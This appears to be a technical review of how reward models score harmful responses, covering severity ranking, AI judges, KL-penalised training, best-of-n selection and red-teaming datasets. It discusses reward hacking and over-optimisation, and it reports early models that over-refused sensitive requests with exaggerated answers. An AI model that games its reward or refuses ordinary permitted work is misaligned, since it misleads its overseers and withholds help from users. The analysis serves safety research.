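Severity seems harder to judge than whether a response is harmful at all, and the clearest evidence comes from an older, smaller model. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced a dataset of safety judgements, trained a "cost model" to score how harmful a response is, with positive scores for harmful responses and negative scores for harmless ones. On test data, the model gave 95.6% of responses the right sign but put only 74.4% of pairs in the right order.

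Together, the two figures imply that most of the errors came from pairs with two harmful or two harmless responses. If a pair contains one harmful and one harmless response and both signs are right, the order must be right too. These mixed pairs should therefore be in the right order at least 91% of the time, unless wrong signs are unusually common in them. If half of all pairs were mixed, for example, accuracy on the rest would be at most 58%.

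Some of those errors may not matter. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that this kind of training forces a cost model to treat one of two harmless answers as more harmful than the other. Low accuracy on such pairs could mean that neither answer was more harmful. The published accuracy doesn't separate these pairs from pairs of two harmful responses, and responses close in harmfulness are harder to rank anyway.

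In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the internal states of reward models contain information about severity. They froze each reward model and trained a simple classifier on the internal state from which the model computes its score. The test responses came from PKU-SafeRLHF, which grades harm from 0 to 3. The classifier had to label each response as harmless or harmful in the easy version of the task, and as harmless, minor harm or greater harm in the hard version.

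| Model | Harmless or harmful | Harmless, minor or greater harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 90.9% | 87.3% |
| QRM-LLaMA-3.1-8B-v2 | 86.5% | 81.7% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-13B | 80.2% | 70.1% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, not a reward model | 78.1% | 73.1% |
| UltraRM-13B | 54.5% | 48.0% |

The best reward models lost only a few points when the classifier had to separate minor from greater harm, so they evidently contain a good deal of information about severity. But the classifier was trained separately on more than 12,000 labelled responses, and the reward model's single score may not use the same information. Ordinary chat models also did fairly well, which suggests that much of this information is present before any training on preferences. UltraRM did much worse than the chat model of the same size, so a reward model can also have far less of this information in usable form.

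Even the hard version merges the two most serious levels of harm, so it can show whether a model distinguishes minor harm from serious harm, but not whether it distinguishes serious harm from extreme harm, where the saturation problem is worst.

Pairs of harmful responses are easy to find. Kumar and colleagues checked PKU-SafeRLHF with GPT-4o-mini and found a safe rejected response in only 2.1% of pairs. Most of the chosen responses were unsafe too, so at least 80% of the pairs contain two unsafe responses by GPT-4o-mini's judgments. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) collected harmlessness preferences separately from helpfulness preferences, so these pairs come with suitable labels.

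Developers often throw away pairs in which both responses are unsafe. Kumar and colleagues kept only pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, which left 6,962 of the original 43,452. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) did the same after finding that pairs of two safe or two unsafe responses made its safety reward model perform worse on its own test. A reading of these pairs showed little difference in safety between the responses, and the paper concluded that the labels were adding noise. Dropping the pairs makes sense for a reward model that only has to tell safe responses from unsafe ones, but it also removes the direct evidence about which of two unsafe responses is worse.

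### Can automated judges supply the right order?

Any test of severity needs trustworthy labels, and many labels now come from AI judges. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested nearly 20 automated measures of harm. Each harmful prompt had four harmful responses and eight harmless ones (three safe, three irrelevant and two useless). A measure got full marks on a prompt if it scored all four harmful responses above all eight harmless ones, and partial credit if it scored them above only the safe ones.

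Language models prompted to act as judges separated harmful responses from refusals, warnings and safer alternatives more than 93% of the time. They did badly on empty promises, such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with no guide after it. One judge was instructed to treat these as safe but still gave them an average harm score of 0.96 out of 1. It rated an empty promise to explain how to steal a neighbour's puppy as more harmful than a response that described methods.

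The best prompted judge scored 0.750 overall. A simple measure that counts words shared with a known harmful answer scored 0.823, the highest among the existing methods. That measure needs a harmful reference answer for every prompt, so it is little use for finding unexpected failures. Its success shows that judges with a much better grasp of language can still rely on superficial signs of compliance. Yang and colleagues didn't rank the four harmful responses against one another, so their benchmark, like RewardBench 2, doesn't test judgments of severity.

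Many judges grade responses on a scale, but the scales measure different things. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses a five-point scale for the harm that a response would enable, from none to catastrophic. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also uses a five-point scale, but for how fully the response carries out a harmful request. Complete instructions for a minor, reversible harm would score only 2 on the first scale but 5 on the second. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) uses a four-level scale that also accounts for how likely the harm is. A reward model could match one of these scales closely and another poorly.

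Human checks of a judge often don't test its full grading scale. The judge in *MHSafeEval* (2026) grades harm in mental-health conversations from 1 to 5. To validate it, two experts labelled 100 conversations as harmful or not, and any grade of 2 or more counted as harmful, so the check can't show whether a 5 is worse than a 3. Agreement was 78–87%, but only fair after correcting for chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.33 to 0.39).

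Researchers who have compared finer judgements have found moderate agreement. In *StereoTales* (2026), 23 language models rated the harmfulness of 1,580 stereotypes. Individual models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.46 to 0.59, and averaging all 23 models raised the correlation to 0.64. *SHARP* (2026) found that AI judges agreed moderately when ordering prompts by the severity of the resulting harm, and that agreement varied with the type of harm. Its rankings of whole models were more stable, but a reward model has to order individual responses.

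Pooling more judgements seems to improve rankings, but averaging can make the grades themselves less useful. In *UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark of errors with different consequences, human and AI rankings of those consequences agreed more closely as the researchers pooled more judgements from either humans or AIs. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) combined three AI judges of responses to mental-health crises and found that the average did no better than the best single judge. The researchers think this is probably because averaging pulls grades towards the middle of the scale. That would remove the extreme grades, which matter most to someone studying the worst responses.

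People disagree about these responses too. In that study, one of the two experts gave the higher rating in 33.2% of cases, and the other did in only 6.8%. They applied different standards to the same scale, so a mismatch between a reward model and one expert doesn't necessarily mean the reward model is wrong.

### Calibration at the bottom of the scale

Much less evidence exists on whether margins between bad responses are well calibrated. Bai and colleagues' calibration check grouped pairs only by margin, so a group with a margin of 1 could contain pairs of two excellent responses, two harmful ones or one of each. The group could be well calibrated overall even if the model was overconfident about the excellent pairs and underconfident about the harmful ones. The researchers did conclude that calibration worsened at high scores, which was one of their reasons for collecting more good responses,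 but they drew no similar conclusion about low scores.

RewardBench 2 includes 102 questions with several equally correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should exceed the spread among the correct ones. The leading models scored between 67% and 91% on these questions. A similar test with equally dangerous answers would show whether a reward model makes large, arbitrary distinctions among them, which is a real possibility when the training data only loosely constrains their scores.

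A reward model's scores can also be wrong about harm even when its probabilities are well calibrated to preferences. Elhassan and colleagues ranked AI models by how often clinicians preferred their answers and found that some of the most preferred had substantial rates of safety failures and negative average ratings for harmlessness. The models didn't all answer the same mix of cases, so the results don't reliably rank them by safety. But if clinicians sometimes prefer the less safe answer, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will score that answer higher.

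### A test that would separate the explanations

None of these studies varies how much of the training data concerns bad responses and then measures accuracy at each level of quality while holding the gaps equal. Pukdee and colleagues' experiment with extra low-scoring responses comes closest, but a reward model supplied both its training and test labels.

A better test would start with responses of every quality to the same prompts, including innocent prompts like the mould question. Researchers would have to search deliberately for rare failures. Several people would compare each test pair to measure how often people prefer one response to the other. Researchers would use separate harm ratings, rather than any reward model's score, to place each pair on the scale.

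The researchers would then match the pairs by difficulty. They might assemble three groups of pairs, one each for excellent, mediocre and harmful responses, in which about 73% of people prefer the same response, which corresponds to a true margin of 1. A perfect reward model would agree with a single annotator 73% of the time in every group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 70% in one group, the researchers would need about 3,500 pairs per group, far more than the 450 safety items in RewardBench 2.

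Researchers would also need to control the training data. They could train two reward models from the same language model with the same number of labels, one with labels mostly on good responses and the other with labels spread evenly across the quality scale. If having too few labels on bad responses is the cause, the first model should do worse than the second, especially on the harmful pairs. If both do equally badly on those pairs, the pairs are probably harder for some other reason.

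He and colleagues used part of this design. They kept the distribution of score differences similar while varying the quality of the chosen response, which scored at least 8 in one group and at most 6 in another. Language models trained on the high-scoring group did 9.35 points better overall than those trained on the low-scoring group, but none of the benchmarks tested safety.

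## When do errors about bad responses change the trained model?

There is a good argument that top-heavy data is what a developer needs. Suppose a reward model can't distinguish the bleach-and-ammonia recipe from vague advice to scrub, but scores both well below the good answers. Training will then steer the chatbot away from both, so the developer would gain little from labels that rank one against the other.

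### The case for the top of the scale

Developers rarely train for the highest score alone. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy, so that training maximises

average score − β × KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how much training has changed the model's response probabilities. It is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained model's responses, where π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of response y before and after training. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

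At the optimum, r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) has to be the same for every response. If it weren't, moving a little probability from a response with a lower value to one with a higher value would improve the total. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a weight that grows exponentially with its score. One extra point multiplies the weight by 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

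*Chasing the Tail*, which appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, uses this formula to find out which scoring errors do the most damage. Its theory assumes that the true quality of the base policy's responses is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The reward model hands out the same set of scores but may give them to the wrong responses. The KL divergence then depends only on β. The win rate, which is the chance that the trained model's response beats a random one from the base policy, is

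the average of q(u) over all scores u from 0 to 1, weighted by e^(u/β)

where q(u) is the true quality of the response that scores u. The paper compares reward models that put the best or the worst responses in reverse order. Its formula gives these win rates:

| Responses ranked in reverse | Win rate, β = 0.1 | Win rate, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Worst 10% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
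| Worst half | 89.8% | 98.0% |
| Best 10% | 89.0% | 91.9% |
| Best half | 59.5% | 52.0% |

If a reward model ranks the worst half of responses in reverse order, the trained model's win rate falls by at most 0.2 percentage points. Reversing the best half does severe damage, and weakening the penalty makes it worse, which is classic over-optimisation. The effects differ because the top tenth of scores receives 63% of the weight at β = 0.1, while the bottom tenth receives less than 0.01%. The paper also finds that a reward model that ranks only the top 10% correctly comes close to the best possible win rate once the trained model has moved a moderate distance from its starting point.

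The experiments used rubrics instead of ordinary reward models. GPT-4.1 wrote a list of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, and a smaller model checked which ones a response met. The score was the weighted share of criteria met. To refine a rubric, GPT-4.1 compared two responses and added criteria that told them apart. "Good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each further round compared the two highest-scoring candidates, so data collection focused on the top responses about as much as possible. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each version of the rubrics, and GPT-4.1 compared the trained models' answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model from the same family.

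| Rubrics refined with | Accuracy on strong responses | Accuracy on weak responses | Win rate, general | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.3% | 66.2% | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
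| Four great pairs from varied models | 47.9% | 69.8% | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

(Ties count as errors, so an accuracy below 50% isn't necessarily worse than guessing.)

The clearest comparison is between the second and third rows. The great pair improved accuracy more on strong responses and less on weak ones, and the resulting model was better in all three fields. In longer training runs on health and finance, models trained on the unrefined or once-refined rubrics peaked early and then got worse, while those trained on the varied great pairs kept their gains for much longer. The last two rows fit the theory less well, since accuracy on strong responses fell while win rates rose, but the differences are small.

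This supports collecting good responses when the goal is higher average quality. However, the "weak" responses were ordinary attempts by a base model, and the study didn't test dangerous ones. In the health rubrics, good pairs also produced more of the new penalties and prohibitions than great pairs did (56.5% against 43.5%), and someone worried about the worst responses might want those criteria too.

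### When a bad response gets a good score

The theory in *Chasing the Tail* considers errors that leave each response near its correct rank. When the reward model reverses the order of the worst 10%, those responses all still get scores in the bottom 10%. Giving a terrible response a top score is worse. If a reward model swapped the scores of the worst 1% and the best 1%, then by the same formula the worst 1% of responses would make up 9.5% of the trained model's output with β = 0.1, and 39% with β = 0.02. The win rates would fall to 80.6% and 59.0%.

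So the argument for focusing preference data on the best responses applies to the responses the reward model scores highest, which can include bad ones. Whether such data is safe depends on how often a reward model trained on it, which scores bad responses less accurately, gives one of them a very high score.

Best-of-n selection is the simplest place to study this, because it involves no training. In October 2026 two groups published analyses of it. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, start from a known formula for the average true quality of the selected response:

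V(n) = ∫ Q(u) × n × u^(n−1) du, for u from 0 to 1

Here u is a response's percentile by score, and Q(u) is the average true quality at that percentile. As n grows, the formula puts nearly all its weight on the highest percentiles. With n = 64, half of the winners come from roughly the top 1% of scores.

They then suppose that a score is true quality plus a random error, and that true quality has an upper limit. If the errors follow a bell curve and are equally large for good and bad responses, a larger n always helps. With Laplace errors, which have somewhat fatter tails, the gains level off. With heavy-tailed errors, where enormous mistakes are rare but not negligible, the highest scores become unrelated to quality, and selecting with a very large n is no better than choosing at random.

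A fourth case, in which errors are larger for bad responses than for good ones, is the main worry with top-heavy data. Even normally distributed errors can then make best-of-n worse than a random choice, because an extreme score requires a large error and large errors are more common among the bad responses. In simulations where errors grew as quality fell, true quality clearly declined at large n in four of six settings, and the largest drop was 1.94 standard deviations. One of those four settings had a ranking accuracy of 82.8%, which would look good on a benchmark. In all six settings where errors grew as quality rose, quality was highest at the largest n tested, 512.

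These statements apply to large n, but at ordinary n the size of the error matters a great deal. Suppose ordinary answers have scores averaging 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and one answer in 10,000 is harmful, with harmful answers' scores averaging −3. If the standard deviation of the harmful answers' scores is 2, best-of-64 returns a harmful answer only about 0.3 times as often as a single sample would. If it is 4, best-of-64 returns one about six times as often. The reward model would rank a harmful answer below a random ordinary one 91% of the time when the standard deviation is 2 and 77% of the time when it is 4. Looser scores for harmful answers are therefore harmless up to a standard deviation of around 2.4, above which best-of-64 returns harmful answers more often than a single sample would.

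### Wrong answers that win

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe the same process as a race between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. For bell-curve scores, the highest of n is roughly the mean plus the standard deviation times √(2 log n). The means decide the race when n is small, and the standard deviations decide it when n is large. If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong ones the larger spread, the wrong side catches up at about

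n* = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

For one reward model on grade-school maths problems, the average scores differed by 1.2 and the standard deviations were about 0.70 and 1.18, so the formula gives an n* of about 22.

To see what happens with real scores, the researchers took 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, covering maths, formal proofs and programming. Each pair had 10,000 sampled responses, which they scored with six reward models. In 70.8% of cases, the scores of wrong answers had a lower mean and a higher variance than those of correct answers.

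Overall accuracy still kept rising with n. With an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, it rose from 33.5% at n = 32 to 39.5% at n = 8,192. In the cases where Yano and colleagues identified reward hacking, it fell from 15.7% to 4.9%, but those are the cases that went wrong, so the drop doesn't show how common the problem is. A large variance can also come from very low scores, which are never selected. On the grade-school problems, the wrong answers' scores extended further down than up for all six reward models. This may be why the warning sign was so much more common than the failure.

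Gui and colleagues also found few failures in real data. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses to each prompt, and compared the four highest-scoring responses with the average response. The top four were less often correct in six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in programming. In that domain, choosing the highest-scoring of the 32 responses instead of a random one lowered the share of correct responses by 17.1 percentage points with one reward model, and by 7.6 even with a 340-billion-parameter one. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where limiting the number of responses to choose from would help about as well as their own measure of the top scores.

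Details that seem minor can affect these failures. On a set of competition maths problems, one reward model's accuracy peaked at n = 64 when it was given both question and answer, with no clear decline afterwards. When it was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by 6 points at n = 256. There was no clear decline when the researchers kept the usual message format and masked the question, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the problem.

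Both studies measure correctness, not harm. Wrong answers to maths problems are common and mostly harmless, while a pool of 32 responses would almost never contain a dangerous answer to the mould question. Best-of-n also can't make any response more than n times as likely as before. With n = 16, even the worst possible reward model could raise a rate of one in 10,000 only to about one in 600.

### What an overestimate does under a penalty

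Training with a penalty has no such limit. If the reward model overestimates a response's score by d, the optimum multiplies that response's odds, relative to any correctly scored response, by

e^(d/β)

If a harmful response has a true score of −8 but the reward model learns −2, then with β = 1 the trained model is about 400 (e^6) times as likely to produce it as the developer intended. Saturation makes this error easy to make because both scores rank the response last.

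However, a tiny probability can still be tiny after being multiplied by 400. The next table shows how often the optimal trained model would give the harmful response, assuming that ordinary responses all score 0 and the base policy gives the harmful response once in 10,000 samples.

| β | Learned score −8 (correct) | Learned score −2 | Learned score +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 74,000 | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 6,100 |
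| 1 | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 74,000 | 1 in 1,400 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 89 billion | 1 in 550,000 | 1 in 180 |
| 0.1 | Practically never | 1 in 5 trillion | Nearly always |

In the middle column, the harmful response is rarer than it was in the base policy at every β. Reducing β raises the relative error to about 160,000 at β = 0.5, but the actual rate keeps falling. In the last column, reducing β makes a rare failure the model's usual answer. A response gains probability only if its learned score is above β log Z, which is very close to 0 here. When ordinary scores vary, this threshold is higher than their average and rises towards the top score as β shrinks.

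If the aim is only to improve on the base policy, defenders of top-heavy data are right about errors that stay below the threshold. But the 400-fold error still matters at scale. Over a billion replies to prompts like this one, a correct score would lead to about 34 harmful replies, and the learned score to about 13,500.

### Responses that training never samples

The formula describes an optimum, and real training may stop far short of it. The algorithm samples responses, scores them and adjusts the model, so it gets no direct feedback on a response that is never sampled. If a harmful answer has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each sample, and a training run draws 100,000 samples where it could appear, there is a 90% chance that the answer is never sampled, in which case even a perfect reward model would not score it.

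More samples help less than one might expect. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policy gradient training, the standard form of reinforcement learning for language models, in an idealised setting where every possible response affects every update. For responses with nothing in common, the logit of y (the internal number that determines its probability) changes at the rate

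π(y) × (score of y − current average score)

A harmful answer that scores 1.5 below the average and has a probability of one in 10,000 gets a push of 0.00015. An equally bad answer with a probability of one in 10 gets a push 1,000 times as strong. If two reward functions disagree only about sufficiently improbable responses, training on either provably gives nearly the same model. This guarantee covers a limited training time, and the longer the training, the rarer the responses have to be.

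This gives less reason to worry about scoring errors, but it also reduces the benefit of getting the scores right. The correct score of −8 in the table corresponds to a rate of one in 30 million, but training might leave the response far more common than that because it hardly ever comes up during training. In practice, a model also learns from similar responses. Training it against other advice to mix cleaning products should also make the bleach-and-ammonia recipe less likely, to the extent that the model treats them as related. This effect may be incomplete, which would fit the rare harmful answers that repeated sampling still finds in finished models.

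An overrated rare response spreads slowly for the same reason. In the simplest version of the theory, training settles on the highest-scoring response in a time at most proportional to one over that response's initial probability. A short run could therefore end before overrating a one-in-10,000 response has much effect, but the same error might matter in a longer run with the same reward model.

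### Which errors matter for training

Shang and colleagues use this analysis to sort errors by what they do to the trained model:

| Error in the reward model | Typical effect |
|---|---|
| A wrong score that is still below the model's initial average | None, unless the response is actually the best one |
| A wrong score for a very improbable response | Almost none |
| Too low a score for a mediocre response that is likelier than the best one | Training can speed up |
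| A middling score for a bad response that is likelier than the best one | Training can slow down |
| The highest score for a bad response | Over-optimisation |

The third row is the surprising one. In a simulation, the best response had a true score of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and all the others had −1. When the mediocre response started out more likely than the best one, training on the true scores moved the model towards the mediocre response, where it stayed for a long time. Scoring the mediocre response −1 instead made the model move directly to the best one. The delay under the true scores can provably be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough.

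The first row supports the argument for focusing on the top responses. The model's average score rises during training, so a response that starts below the average generally stays below it. In that case, misranking two terrible responses doesn't affect progress. The fourth row shows that giving a bad response a middling score can be a problem, because the model can stall around that response even though better ones score higher.

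From these categories they derive a "harm-aware" version of ranking accuracy, where "harm" means damage to training, not dangerous content. This metric does not penalize a wrong ranking if every rejected response in the comparison scores below the language model's average. To test it, they trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models. A separate reward model supplied the "true" scores.

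Harm-aware accuracy was usually better than ordinary accuracy at predicting which reward model would improve a language model most. But the rank correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving less weight to improbable responses didn't consistently help either. The categories may be right in theory, but knowing which errors to disregard explains only a small part of why some reward models improve language models more than others. The tests also measured average improvement on general prompts, which one harmful reply in every 10,000 would barely change. A developer who selected reward models by this measure would have no particular reason to notice a problem with the worst responses.

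### When the penalty does not protect

The KL penalty may not contain the reward model's remaining errors, even though a model that stays close to the base policy should rarely give responses that the base policy rarely gave. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy, while its true quality is no better than the base policy's.

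For example, suppose the chance that a response scores above t is 1/t², which is a heavy tail. Scores above 10,000 then occur once in 100 million samples and average 20,000. A policy that produces them once in 1,000 samples raises its average score by about 20, with a KL divergence of only about 0.01, because 99.9% of its responses are the same as before. If scores instead followed a bell curve with standard deviation 1, raising the average by 20 would need a KL divergence of at least 200. If the extreme scores belong to harmful responses, the policy could give one harmful reply in every 1,000 and incur only a small KL penalty.

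Kwa and colleagues also prove that if true quality has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty enough makes the optimal policy's true quality arbitrarily high. But top-heavy data threatens the independence condition, because it would make the errors larger for bad responses. In Gui and colleagues' simulations of best-of-n, light tails weren't enough to prevent failure in that case.

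The two reward models they examined, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, looked light-tailed. The larger one's scores for 16,000 ordinary responses roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for text with extreme scores. Using the best text they found in 1% of replies would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03, a small gain for so large a divergence. However, the distribution of scores is only indirect evidence about the distribution of errors, and 16,000 samples reveal little about events rarer than about one in 16,000. Training might also never find the catastrophic policies, even where they exist. A developer can rule out this particular failure by capping the scores.

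A cap doesn't restore a general guarantee. In a summary of work with Leon Lang and others for a 2025 machine learning conference, Lukas asks when a low average error in the reward model ensures a good policy. For training without a penalty, the permissible error is proportional to the probability of the rarest case in the data, so it is impractically small for language. Even with a penalty, if every prompt has at least one bad response that the base policy is unlikely enough to give, some reward model with a very low average error will lead to a bad policy.

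The exponential formula shows why. Suppose again that ordinary responses score 0 and a harmful response has a true score of −3 and a base probability p. The harmful response makes up more than half of the trained model's output if its learned score reaches β log(1/p). With β = 1 and p at one in 10,000, that requires an error of about 12 points, which adds only 0.0012 to the average error. At one in a billion, it requires an error of about 24 points, which adds almost nothing to the average. As the response gets rarer, the required error grows slowly, while its contribution to the average shrinks nearly in proportion to p. Lukas gives the example of harmful answers written with a cat emoji in place of every space. The training data might contain almost none of these, so a reward model could score them highly without noticeably raising its average error.

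This worst-case result shows that such a reward model exists, not that ordinary training would produce one, and Lukas notes that deep learning often does better than the worst case. An error of 12 points on dangerous household advice seems unlikely for a model trained on a lot of text about chemistry. With β = 0.1, though, an error of 4 points would be enough.

### Changing the penalty

Some of the danger comes from the exponential weights, and other penalties produce weights that grow more slowly with score. Replacing the KL divergence with the χ² divergence, a related measure, makes a response's weight proportional to its score. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, ordinary answers score 0.5, and a harmful answer with a base rate of one in 10,000 wrongly scores 1. Exponential weights with β = 0.1 would raise its rate to 1.5%. Proportional weights would raise it only to 0.02%, but they would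 also raise an excellent response with the same score and base rate only to 0.02%.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, try to get the benefits of both by adjusting the weights for each prompt. Their method samples n responses and looks at how the highest scores are distributed. If high scores are rare, it uses nearly exponential weights, in order to find the few outstanding responses. If many responses score near the maximum, which they call a heavy tail, it moves towards proportional weights. (This is a different use of the term from the one in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, where it refers to rare but enormous values.)

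They tested it on maths and multiple-choice questions with three language models and four reward models, and on general instructions with a smaller language model. As n rose to 1,024, ordinary best-of-n typically improved and then got worse. Proportional weights avoided the decline but stopped improving early. The adaptive method reached higher true quality than proportional weights and avoided most of the decline. Its estimate of the tail is noisy with fewer than 50 samples. None of the tests measured harm.

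The method also has to infer danger from the scores alone. When Gui and colleagues tried to predict failures from the spread of the top scores, without checking which answers were correct, their predictions were worse than guessing. A cluster of high scores looks the same whether the responses are excellent or overrated, so distinguishing the two requires labels on the responses.

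## What changes when bad responses are collected on purpose?

Developers can collect labels on bad responses without waiting for the base policy to produce them, either by paying people to provoke harmful replies or by searching automatically for replies that a reward model scores wrongly. Bai and colleagues' red-teaming data is the best-known early attempt, but it contains few examples of very good responses.

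### Conversations that got worse

In the red-teaming task, the crowdworker picked the more harmful of two replies at each turn, and the conversation continued from that reply.

Suppose one reply in five handles a harmful request skilfully, whatever came before. If the worker always continues from the worse of two replies, the conversation continues from a skilful reply only when both are skilful, which happens 4% of the time. If the worker always continues from the better one, the conversation continues from a skilful reply 36% of the time. A conversation typically contained about four comparisons. The fourth would follow three skilful replies in about one in 15,600 conversations under the first rule, and one in 21 under the second.

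Bai and colleagues chose the first rule so that workers could fully exploit the models' weaknesses, which suited other research at Anthropic. They later concluded that models could learn from the data what to avoid, but not what to do instead. They had hoped for a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the person out of it. Their models never learned what such an answer looks like beyond the first turn.

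Many of the project's earlier language models gave the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. On red-team prompts, a trained model's replies scored near the top of the range that the harmlessness comparisons covered, while its replies to ordinary requests stayed well within the range of the helpfulness data. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness. The reward model had been trained on few excellent answers to harmful requests, and training pushed the language model's replies into the high-scoring range where that data was sparse.

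The two kinds of comparison also conflict. A reward model trained mainly to judge helpfulness did much worse than chance on harmlessness, and vice versa. Reward models trained on a mixture handled both, and the proportions mattered less for larger models. The researchers partly fixed the over-caution by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They advise others to let workers choose the better reply, but in early trials some workers found it confusing to provoke harm and then pick the least harmful reply, and they often made mistakes.

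The reward model trained on the mixed data could detect harm outside its training set. Bai and colleagues tested it on Bot Adversarial Dialogues, a collection of conversations with other AI systems, and it gave significantly lower scores to replies that people had marked as harmful. They didn't run the same test on a reward model trained without the red-team data, so we can't tell how much of this ability came from that data.

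Annotation guidelines can directly reward skilful answers over plain refusals. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a project on models that take images as well as text, told annotators to give a plain refusal, such as "I can't answer this question", 0 for harmlessness and to keep scores of 2 and 3 for well-reasoned responses that explain how to reduce the harm. But the guidelines also ask for thorough, detailed explanations, so a reward model could learn to favour long answers.

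### What harmlessness datasets contain

A dataset collected for harmlessness can contain few examples of good behaviour. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 of the "chosen" responses in the public release of the red-team data. They called a response acceptable if it refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful.

| Chosen response | Share |
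|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful, such as nonsense or a repeat of the question | 44.5% |
| Harmful | 43.7% |

The researchers did the labelling themselves and read each conversation only once, so the exact shares are uncertain. Still, the low share of acceptable responses fits Bai and colleagues' own diagnosis.

The damage that harmful chosen responses do depends on how a developer uses them. A reward model can still learn which of two harmful responses is worse, but a language model that learns to imitate the chosen responses learns to produce harmful text. Chehbouni and colleagues' experiments began with this kind of imitation, a standard step before DPO.

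The requests varied just as much as the responses. Some workers asked about violent crimes, while one asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup. The dataset has no labels for severity, so a developer can't easily pick out the serious cases.

These findings are compatible with Kumar and colleagues' result that most rejected responses in the same release were safe. They examined 49,388 single-turn pairs, more than the roughly 44,000 comparisons in the whole red-team collection, so many of their pairs must have come from the helpfulness data, where a rejected response is often just less useful. When they combined these pairs with PKU-SafeRLHF and kept only those with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, 10,931 of 92,840 pairs (11.8%) remained. This percentage matches the audit's by coincidence.

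Removing preference pairs can make a model safer without making it better overall. *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (2025) describes inspecting PKU-SafeRLHF with an automatic safety classifier. Training without a small subset of the data made the model significantly safer under the same settings. It didn't necessarily improve the trade-off between safety and helpfulness, so some of the added safety may have come from less helpful answers.

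Bad examples can also drop out after collection. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), a language model had to label the attributes of prompts in a fixed format. It failed on eight prompts, mostly harmful ones about self-harm, because it refused or wrote a supportive message instead. Those replies may be right for a person in distress, but they don't label the prompt. A developer who discards such failures loses examples from one of the categories that were hardest to find.

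Collecting more ordinary preferences is a poor substitute for collecting bad responses on purpose, even when the annotators are experts. In 19.8% of Elhassan and colleagues' medical comparisons, the answer clinicians preferred was no better than the alternative on any safety criterion, so a reward model can't learn anything about safety from those votes.

### Adding safety data to Llama 2

Meta reversed the red-teaming rule when it trained its Llama 2 chat models. Annotators wrote a prompt they thought would provoke an unsafe response, then chose the safest of several responses (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *LLAMA 2*). Under the guidelines, a good response addressed any immediate danger first, then explained the risks, and gave further information if possible. The annotators also wrote a few thousand example answers. The language model soon produced safe answers that were often more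 detailed than the average annotator's, so Bai and colleagues' advice seems practical.

Touvron and colleagues then tested the effect of adding more safety data. They trained six versions of the model, each on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. Even the version with all the safety data had about nine helpfulness examples for every safety example.

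As the amount of safety data increased, the average safety score on risky prompts rose substantially, and very low scores gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed about the same, which the researchers suggest was because the model already had plenty of helpfulness data.

This is encouraging, but the left tail contains only responses that Meta's own reward models scored low, so a bad response that they overrate would not appear in it. If the safety reward model mistakenly gave a high score to the advice to mix bleach and ammonia, the left tail would look the same whether or not the language model still gave that advice. The experiment also varied the language model's training data while using the same reward models to judge every version. It therefore shows that safety data can improve a language model, but not that more bad examples make a reward model more accurate.

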